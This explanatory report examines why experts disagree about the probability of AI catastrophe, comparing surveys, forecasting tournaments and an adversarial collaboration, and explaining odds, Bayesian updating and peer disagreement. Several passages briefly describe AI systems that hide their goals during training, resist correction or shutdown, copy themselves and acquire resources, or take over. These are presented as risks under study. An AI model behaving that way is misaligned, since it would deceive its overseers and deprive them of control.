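# How to respond to the lasting expert disagreement over AI catastrophe

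## The two camps and the ideas needed to compare them

Experts on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is that AI will cause a disaster on the largest scale. Some put the chance well below 1%, others above 50%. Argument has done little to close the gap. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) had specialists and skilled generalist forecasters discuss such threats for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. That leaves the question of what a reasonable person should think when well-informed people stay this far apart, which is partly a question about AI and partly one about belief in general.

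"AI catastrophe" means any disaster on the largest scale caused by AI. "Existential catastrophe" is narrower and means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity's prospects do not recover. In this report, optimists are people who put the chance of AI catastrophe low and pessimists are people who put it high, though many on each side would dislike the label.

For years, mostly specialists argued about AI catastrophe, but in September 2026 the argument reached a mass audience. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI laboratories, resigned with a public post accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), backed Coxon and put the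 chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the technology, had already given a figure of 10% to 20%. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a veteran alignment researcher, also supported the warning and saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

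The critics include the Pentagon, which rejected the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton, is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) grants that superintelligent machines will presumably arrive one day, but complains that nobody has properly explained how intelligence plus a motive would lead to the death of every human being. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) objects to anyone putting a number on the risk at all. Even Hinton is close to the critics on this last point. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him telling CNN that anybody who estimates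 such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess."

### What each camp argues

The pessimists' case begins with the risk that training gives an AI system a goal nobody intended. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe systems that satisfy the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, and warn of systems that seem well behaved in training but reveal other priorities once they are capable enough. If such a system were far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and if it caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Pessimists also cite a precedent. In a project described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposed views worked together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. The "concerned" group pointed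 out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as it did for large mammals on most continents when humans arrived.

Most optimists do not claim that AI will stay weak. The "skeptical" group in the same project thought it very likely that AI would outdo people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but doubted that this would lead to extinction. They reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, killing everyone is hard, and societies tend to respond when they see danger coming. LeCun made a similar argument on the technical side in a podcast interview analysed in *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025). He expected capabilities to arrive gradually and each new threat to meet a countermeasure, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages the way a spam filter blocks junk. Optimists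 also distrust forecasts that rest on long theoretical arguments. For example, if an argument has five steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is only about a third.

The two camps differ mostly in what they predict, and less in their values. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman Podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones to find root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of these were about what causes what, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree over whether capability will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep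 up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and people often leave their values unspoken. But the Forecasting Research Institute's project lasted months, during which unspoken values could have emerged, and there too the main differences were over how AI would develop and how the world would respond.

### Credences, odds and evidence

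Rival predictions are easier to compare when they are stated as credences. A credence is a degree of belief written as a probability between 0 and 1, so a person with a credence of 0.1 in rain thinks rain is 10% likely. AI researchers use the slang term p(doom) for a credence in the worst outcomes from AI. Axios notes that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, depending on the speaker.

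Gold objects that when the head of alignment science at a famous laboratory gives a p(doom) of 10%, most people hear an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold is right about the record. A weather forecaster who often gives a 70% chance of rain can check whether it rained on about seven in ten of those days, but there is no comparable check for p(doom). That is a reason not to trust a figure because of the speaker's job title, but it doesn't show that people can do without credences. A credence expresses how confident someone is rather than measuring the risk, and people who decline to give a number still have some level of confidence, which affects what they are willing to do about the risk.

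To see how evidence should change a credence, it helps to switch from probabilities to odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A credence of 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

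Suppose testers report that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Suppose also that two people agree about what the report is worth: each thinks it had a 50% chance of appearing if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe this century, and a 5% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 50 / 5 = 10. (The figures are invented for the example.)

| | Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after |
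|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | about 9% |
| Pessimist | 20% | 1 to 4 | 10 to 4 | about 71% |

Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, and both are more worried than before. The gap between their probabilities has grown from 19 percentage points to about 62, but the ratio between their odds is unchanged, at roughly 25.

The real gap is bigger. At the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the median skeptic gave a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 20%. Those are odds of about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4. Moving the skeptic to the concerned participant's estimate would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208, so even two independent reports like the one in the example would not be enough.

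### When disagreement is itself evidence

Besides direct evidence about AI, other people's opinions can be evidence too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers began rigorous, collective work on disagreement only in the 21st century.

Another person's opinion sometimes gives you little reason to change your own. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen, 2007) gives two examples. In the first, a friend thinks it fairly likely that Christensen had cereal for breakfast, but Christensen vividly remembers having bacon and eggs, which is evidence the friend lacks. In the second, a friend is convinced that their own child is the best violinist in the school. Both the friend and Christensen have heard the child play many times, so they share the evidence, but parents are known to be partial.

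The hard case is disagreement with an epistemic peer, someone about as likely as you to be right on the question. You have to judge whether someone is a peer before you count the disagreement, because otherwise you could rule out anyone who disagreed with you on the ground that their answer was wrong.

Christensen's best-known example is a restaurant bill. Five friends, who can all see the bill, agree to add a 20% tip and split the total evenly. You work out the shares in your head and become highly confident that each person owes $43; a friend does the same and becomes just as confident of $45. The two of you have done this many times, and when your answers have differed, each has been right as often as the other. Neither of you is unusually tired, has drunk more wine than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen concludes that you should lower your confidence in $43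 and raise your confidence in $45 until the two are roughly equal.

For example, suppose you and your friend each get the sum wrong one time in twenty, and your mistakes are independent. Before your friend speaks, you should be 95% confident in your answer. The chance that you are right and your friend is wrong is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The chance that your friend is right and you are wrong is also 4.75%, and the chance that you are both wrong is 0.25%. Once you know that your answers differ, only these three possibilities remain, and you are right in a little under half of the cases. Your confidence should therefore fall from 95% to about 49%, even though you felt no doubt about the sum and have found no mistake in your working.

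Your friend's answer is evidence about your arithmetic, not about the prices on the bill, which you could already see. Evidence about how well someone has reasoned, as opposed to the question they were reasoning about, is called higher-order evidence. *More hope for conciliationism* describes it as evidence that our own states of belief might be flawed. It can also come from sources other than disagreement. Christensen mentions a professor who reads that professors vastly overrate their own teaching, and who should therefore be a little less sure of being a brilliant teacher.

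A bill has one correct answer and a routine for finding it, which is hardly true of forecasting the century. Christensen's second example is closer to that kind of forecasting. Two meteorologists have studied the same data, know the same models and have equally good records, but applying the models takes judgment about which past situations resemble the present one. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Christensen thinks that each should still move toward the other. But the meteorologists will find out tomorrow whether it rains and can judge each other by a long record of forecasts, while people arguing about AI catastrophe have neither advantage.

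Two positions dominate the debate over what peers should do when they learn that they disagree. One is conciliationism, the view that each should move substantially toward the other's opinion.

The steadfast view is that you may sometimes keep your credence even when a peer disagrees. Its defenders can accept Christensen's verdict on the bill and still deny that it applies to every disagreement between peers.

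### Outsiders and members of a camp

Both views assume that you already have an opinion, but many people who hear about AI catastrophe have none, or have one based on a news story or two. Such an outsider is like a sixth diner who cannot see the bill and hears one friend say $43 and another say $45. With no calculation of their own to defend, they have to decide whom to trust and how to combine conflicting opinions into one estimate. They also have to consider which camp they happened to hear from first or more often, since they can easily mistake familiarity for weight of evidence.

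A member of a camp has already worked through the arguments, found one side's more convincing, and may know things that outsiders do not. Ignoring that judgment would mean ignoring real evidence. But the other camp's disagreement calls the member's reasoning into question. "I have looked at the arguments and they are wrong" cannot settle the matter alone, because capable people in the other camp could say the same. The member has to decide how far to move from a view they already hold. Someone inside a laboratory and a forecaster with an excellent record may also need different answers, because they have different evidence.

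An outsider and a member of either camp can work through the disagreement in the same order. They first need to check that the camps are answering the same question, since extinction within a decade and a bad outcome at some point this century are different events. Next, they can look at what the camps did when someone made them argue it out, and whether either camp has a better claim to be right. Only then can they interpret the camps' failure to converge, which might come from bad reasoning or from sound reasoning with different starting points. They also need to weigh reasons that can't be shared, such as confidential knowledge or trained judgment. After that, the outsider can form an estimate and the camp member can revise one. Both then have to decide what to do about the risk, very likely before anyone knows which camp was right.

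## Checking that the camps answer the same question

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three figures that researchers have given for the chance of human extinction from AI. Evan Hubinger said more than 10%, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70%. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, Irving set no deadline, and Williams meant the next three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so the figures can't be ranked as levels of alarm about one event. Someone could agree with Williams and still give a lower overall figure than Hubinger if they were confident that governments would step in.

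Two estimates conflict only if they concern the same outcome, deadline and condition. Who gave the estimates also matters, because researchers can put the same question to very different people.

### The outcome

Even "extinction" needs a definition. In Karger and colleagues' four-month tournament in 2022, it meant a world population below 5,000. Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team asked separately about "catastrophic risk", the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The median superforecaster, drawn from people with top records in short-range forecasting tournaments, usually on world events, gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and a 2.13% chance that it causes a catastrophe. The median AI specialist gave 3% and 12%. Comparing the superforecasters'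 2.13% for catastrophe with the specialists' 3% for extinction would make the two groups seem to nearly agree.

Disempowerment is harder to define. It usually means that people permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they survive. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of the field that works on such risks, asked attendees to estimate the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Their comments show that they did not all interpret the question the same way. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence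 on it, even if no humans of today's kind existed. A third wondered how much control most people have over their own lives even now.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a much stricter definition in its adversarial collaboration. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years, as an existential catastrophe. This definition is exact, but it leaves out one outcome pessimists fear. If AI systems took over, ran a booming economy and kept several million powerless people alive, neither threshold would be crossed. A pessimist could therefore give the Institute a lower estimate than they gave at the Summit without having changed their mind.

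Some surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and can then revise. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the results, the 272 experts thought that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage (from a cyberattack, for example), or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

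The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute set it up to put forecasting questions to the same people repeatedly. Its members are computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The institute's report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* puts the median expert's estimate of the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. So one group of experts appears to be at least ten times as worried as another about the same few years.

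Most of that difference probably comes from the word "catastrophic". The Forecasting Research Institute also asked LEAP about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. A quarter of 62% is about 16%, which is much closer to the MIT figures than 1% is. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is a lower threshold than a million and the MIT experts judged each kind of risk separately.

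Forecasters can also define the outcome differently because they disagree about when AI is the cause. If terrorists use a chatbot to help design a virus, some forecasters will call the result an AI catastrophe and others a biological one. LEAP's panelists split on this. Some argued that AI is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial in their own right.

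### The deadline

Reports of a forecast can easily change or drop its deadline. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's figure as a chance of more than 10% "within the next decade", but a few lines later restates it as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), gives no deadline.

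Converting between deadlines takes an assumption about when the danger falls. If the chance of catastrophe is p in every decade that humanity gets through, then over n decades it is:

chance over n decades = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

About 7.4 decades remain before the end of 2100, so a steady 10% risk per decade compounds to 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%. But few pessimists think the risk is steady. If someone expects nearly all of it around the time AI first surpasses people, and expects that soon, their estimate for 2100 may be barely higher than their estimate for the next ten years. Hubinger's 10% is compatible with either view. A 20% risk by 2100, spread evenly, comes to about 3% per decade, so someone who says 3% for the next decade may hold the same opinion as someone who says 20% by 2100.

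Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts gave median risk estimates of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, which puts half of the century's risk after 2050. A long enough horizon can also bring the two camps closer. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, its skeptical group gave 30% and its concerned group gave 40%.

### The condition

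Many estimates apply only under certain conditions. LEAP's median forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 2% in a slow-progress world and 10% in a rapid one. In the slow world, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid world it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Quoting either number without its condition would misrepresent the panel. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction from AI when told to assume that transformative AI, or AI as generally capable as a human, would arrive by 2070.

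Estimates can also be conditional on what people do about the risk. The figure of 18 risks out of 24 is conditional on governments and organisations adding no new AI safeguards. When the MIT study's experts assumed cost-effective safeguards instead, only five kinds of risk stayed above 10%. An unconditional estimate is therefore hard to interpret, because an optimist who says 1% may think AI is harmless, or may think it is very dangerous but expect society to deal with it.

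To turn conditional estimates into an overall one, weight each by the chance that its condition holds. LEAP also has a moderate scenario, between the slow and rapid ones, so the sum for one forecaster is:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

Putting in LEAP's medians gives only a rough answer, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. If the moderate world's risk is also between 2% and 10%, the total must be in that range. Where it falls depends on how likely rapid progress is.

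LEAP's first report, in 2025, described 23% as the average expert's chance of rapid progress by 2030, but readers pointed out that the panelists had not given a probability of rapid progress. The 23% was the share of the panel they predicted would choose the rapid scenario as closest to reality in a December 2030 vote. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked about a vote because no official statistic will ever settle which scenario came true.

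Suppose two panelists both answer 23%. One is nearly certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to overestimate progress and vote for "rapid" anyway. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everybody votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. The same answer can therefore reflect very different beliefs about how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now describes the 23% as the share of panelists expected to choose the rapid scenario. In a later wave, covered in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it asked panelists when they expected rapid progress to arrive. Those answers are a better source of weights.

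### Who answered

For years the best-known figure for expert opinion was a 5% chance of extinction or something similar. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. (It ran another wave in 2024, but its *FAQ* lists those results as still to come.) In 2023 the group wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, about 15%. Each respondent got one of three versions of the main extinction question at random, plus a separate question about extremely bad outcomes. The median answer was 10% for one version of the extinction question and 5% for the other two and the separate question. One of the versions with a 5% median had a hundred-year deadline, and the other had none. It seems more likely that researchers were giving a rough number without thinking hard about dates than that they think all the danger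 falls within a century.

Critics have attacked both the sample and the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions came from what he called the "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. But this does not quite answer Dietterich's objection, because asking people about extinction may itself make it seem more plausible.

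An open question avoids that problem. A team at University College London (UCL) asked over 4,000 AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers in the analysis named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, against 10.6% for malicious use. Karanam takes this as a corrective to the headlines about extinction. It does show that extinction is not what most researchers think of first. But 3.4% is a share of people, not a probability, and a researcher who puts extinction at 5% could easily be more worried about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. The UCL and AI Impacts results could both be accurate descriptions of the same people. (The UCL survey also had a response rate of only 4%, as AI Impacts points out.)

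People's opinions about policy don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is either. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Someone who puts the risk at 1% might well agree with them, given the stakes, while someone who puts it at 30% might disagree if they thought a pause would only let less careful developers take the lead.

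*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much the choice of people can matter. It adapted one of the AI Impacts questions for the audience of an event at Harvard. The AI researchers had given a median of 5%, while the audience's median before the event was in the 40–60% range. The wording differed slightly, AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys, and the audience picked from ranges instead of writing a number. But people who choose to attend an event about existential risk are not typical, and the leaders at the Summit are even less so.

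| Source | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts on a standing panel | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Summit on Existential Security, 2026 | 59 leaders in existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
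| Delphi study, 2026 (MIT) | 272 experts on AI risks | Catastrophic harm by 2030, without new safeguards; $100 billion in damage is enough | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| UCL survey (Karanam) | 3,718 AI researchers | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
| Survey reported in November 2026 (Sandle) | AI researchers | Views on frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |
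| 2023 survey (AI Impacts) | 2,778 published AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Median 5%, or 10% in one version |
| 2022 tournament (Karger and colleagues) | Superforecasters and AI specialists | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Medians 2.13% and 12% |

LEAP and the 2022 tournament used almost the same definition of catastrophe, so comparing their results could show whether superforecasters and experts are still far apart. But the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of Wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for that question. For the smaller event, superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts, 70% against 62%. This is weak evidence about the old gap, because a forecaster can expect a $100 billion accident and still think that AI is very unlikely to kill some 800 million people.

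LEAP's median expert gave 10% even when assuming rapid progress, and the specialists of 2022 gave 12% without that assumption. These are different groups of people, so the figures don't show that experts have become less worried.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

In a survey of the public included in the 2022 tournament's report, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% in one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million in another, a factor of roughly 750,000. One version used percentages and the other used odds, but the two also gave respondents different example probabilities, so it's unclear how much each change contributed. Either way, most respondents cannot have had a settled estimate before they were asked. Someone who has never thought about a tiny probability may write "5%" just to mean "unlikely".

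Experts are probably less easily swayed, but the figures they are shown may still act as anchors, pulling their guesses toward them. The background material for the tournament's AI questions listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5%, and one participant suspected that many forecasters had treated the 10% estimates in the material as the extreme end of respectable opinion. Nobody tested whether these figures moved the specialists. Until somebody does, the difference between 3% and 5% in a survey like this means very little, although the difference between 0.1% and 20% is too big to attribute to a list of examples.

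The choice of average also matters. The AI researchers whose median answer was 5% had a mean of 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers, so a journalist could truthfully report either number.

### Translating two estimates into one question

One headline might say that experts put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2%, and another that AI safety leaders put it at 25%. The 2% is LEAP's figure for a slow world, and the 25% is the Summit's median. As odds, they are 1 to 49 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of about 16.

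Both groups could answer this question: if AI progress is rapid by 2030, how likely is AI to kill more than 10% of people within some five-year period before 2100? LEAP's experts have already answered it, and their median estimate was 10%.

The leaders' 25% needs two adjustments, and both involve some guesswork. The condition comes first. The leaders' median date for a 25% chance of AI that could automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy was 2030, so a typical leader might give rapid progress by then a chance of about 25%. They would presumably see more danger in that world, since it leaves less time to prepare. If they put the risk at 40% in the rapid world and 20% otherwise, the overall figure comes out right:

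0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 20% = 25%

The outcome also has to change, because people could lose control of the future without dying in huge numbers. Suppose that half of the futures the leaders had in mind involve deaths on LEAP's scale. That takes the 40% down to 20%. (It ignores disasters that kill a tenth of humanity and leave the rest in charge, which would push the figure back up a little.)

The comparison is now between 10% and 20%, or odds of 1 to 9 and 1 to 4. The odds differ by a factor of 2.25 instead of 16, which leaves less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. But the result depends heavily on the guess about deaths. If every one of those futures involved mass death, the leaders' figure would stay at 40% and the odds would differ by a factor of 6. If only a quarter did, the gap would vanish. The translation also sets aside any disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.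 The 23% in LEAP's first report is a predicted vote share, so its closeness to the leaders' 25% doesn't show that they agree about that too.

Other gaps don't shrink like this, because the two sides were already answering the same question and really do disagree about AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI specialists had the same questions and deadlines, but their median odds differed by a factor of about 6 for catastrophe and 8 for extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the factor was about 208, on a definition that the organisers had checked with some of the concerned side beforehand.

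## What happened when the two camps were asked to argue it out

Neither the 2022 tournament nor the 2023 adversarial collaboration ended in agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran both, and designed the collaboration partly to answer complaints about the tournament.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in threats to humanity such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Only about 30 counted as AI experts. Participants had 59 questions to debate, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts the typical effort at dozens of hours per person.

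The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The two groups worked together only later. Each team wrote up the main arguments its members had made.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback comes so slowly. It is hard to reward accuracy on a question that won't be settled until 2100, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. Each participant gave an estimate and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the most accurate predictions of others' answers earned the highest scores. The organisers also awarded prizes for persuasive written reasons.

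Reciprocal scoring gives people a motive to work out what careful colleagues would conclude, but it can also reward them for knowing the group they are predicting. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that high scorers tended to be less worried. The five AI experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, against 3% for all the AI experts. This favours the optimists only if high scorers are better forecasters in general. Superforecasters were no better than the experts at predicting experts, but they scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members talk to one another a lot.

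The median forecasts were:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, but only about 8 times for 2100. Both groups thought extinction by 2030 very unlikely, so the first ratio matters less than its size suggests. They also agreed about much of what AI would do in the next few years, so they disagreed mainly about the longer-term consequences.

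Discussion barely changed the disagreement, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger and colleagues found that the most worried participants thought other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk were higher than they actually were.

Participants had their own explanations. One recalled, in a comment on the announcement, that feedback often took more than a week, by which time people had forgotten the original reasoning, and that a team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while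 also discussing dozens of other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. If these critics were right, the camps might have come closer to agreement if the participants had been better informed and the discussion better run.

### The 2023 collaboration

The institute tested that with its adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gave a full account in 2024, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

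The 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) came from the tournament. All had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had stood out for the quality of their reasoning. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

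Before the discussions began, the skeptics read a long series of essays arguing that AI could make this century decisive. Most of the debate took place on a moderated online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's credence about the main issue, and the participants wanted ones that would have an answer by 2030. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. Each participant spent about ten minutes on each question, except for a few on which they spent about an hour.

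Over the eight weeks, the skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points. When the medians are converted to odds, the concerned group's fell from 333 times the skeptics' to 208 times, which narrows the gap by only about 8% on a logarithmic scale.

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to the attention AI was starting to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited the kind of evidence the groups had been arguing about, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting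 one who only corrected a typing error. Their mean estimate still fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Opinions varied more within each group than the medians suggest. At the end, the skeptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, and the lowest estimate in the concerned group was 2.4%. In odds, the most worried skeptic and the least worried member of the concerned group were much closer to each other than either was to many people on their own side.

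The groups were also far apart on a question that didn't require human extinction. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 was 32%, and the skeptics' was 1%.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. But scholars in such projects can often run a new study together and look at the result. The people arguing about AI had no such result, so they could only exchange reasons that many of them already knew.

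### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting gap. The simplest, which critics suspected, was that the camps had not engaged properly. The study found moderate evidence against this. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's arguments mostly matched that side's own.

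Skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, and the concerned group reported this argument accurately. The concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right, but the skeptics' account leaves this out. If the skeptics never fully absorbed that argument, they may have understood the individual arguments for concern without seeing why someone would expect disaster by default.

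Some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics as a group. Summarising an argument is also a fairly weak test of understanding, since a student can summarise a philosopher's argument fairly without seeing why anyone finds it persuasive. Still, participants could state the other side's case and had spent weeks discussing it, so ignorance of that case can't explain much of the 208-fold difference between the groups.

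### How to measure a crux

The second explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should disagree less once they know what happened. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this with two measures, which are easiest to follow in an invented example.

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist are waiting to hear whether testers will report a dangerous ability in AI systems by 2030. Each says how likely the report is, and what they would think about existential catastrophe in either case:

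| | Chance of the report | Credence now | If the report comes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Optimist | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Gap | | 19 points | 24.5 points | 9.5 points |

Each person's current credence has to equal the average of the two they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each is. For the optimist, that is 0.1 × 5.5% + 0.9 × 0.5% = 1%. If the two sides weren't equal, the person would already expect to change their mind in a particular direction, and should have done so.

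The **value of information** is how far the answer would move one person on average. The pessimist moves 10 points whatever happens, so the value is 10 points. The optimist moves 4.5 points one time in ten and half a point otherwise:

0.1 × 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 points

The **value of discrimination** is how much closer together the answer would bring two people on average. This needs a single probability for the report, and the two people disagree about that as well. The study takes the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. The pessimist's odds are 1 to 1 and the optimist's are 1 to 9, so the compromise is 1 to 3, or 25%. The expected gap is then:

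0.25 × 24.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 13.25 points

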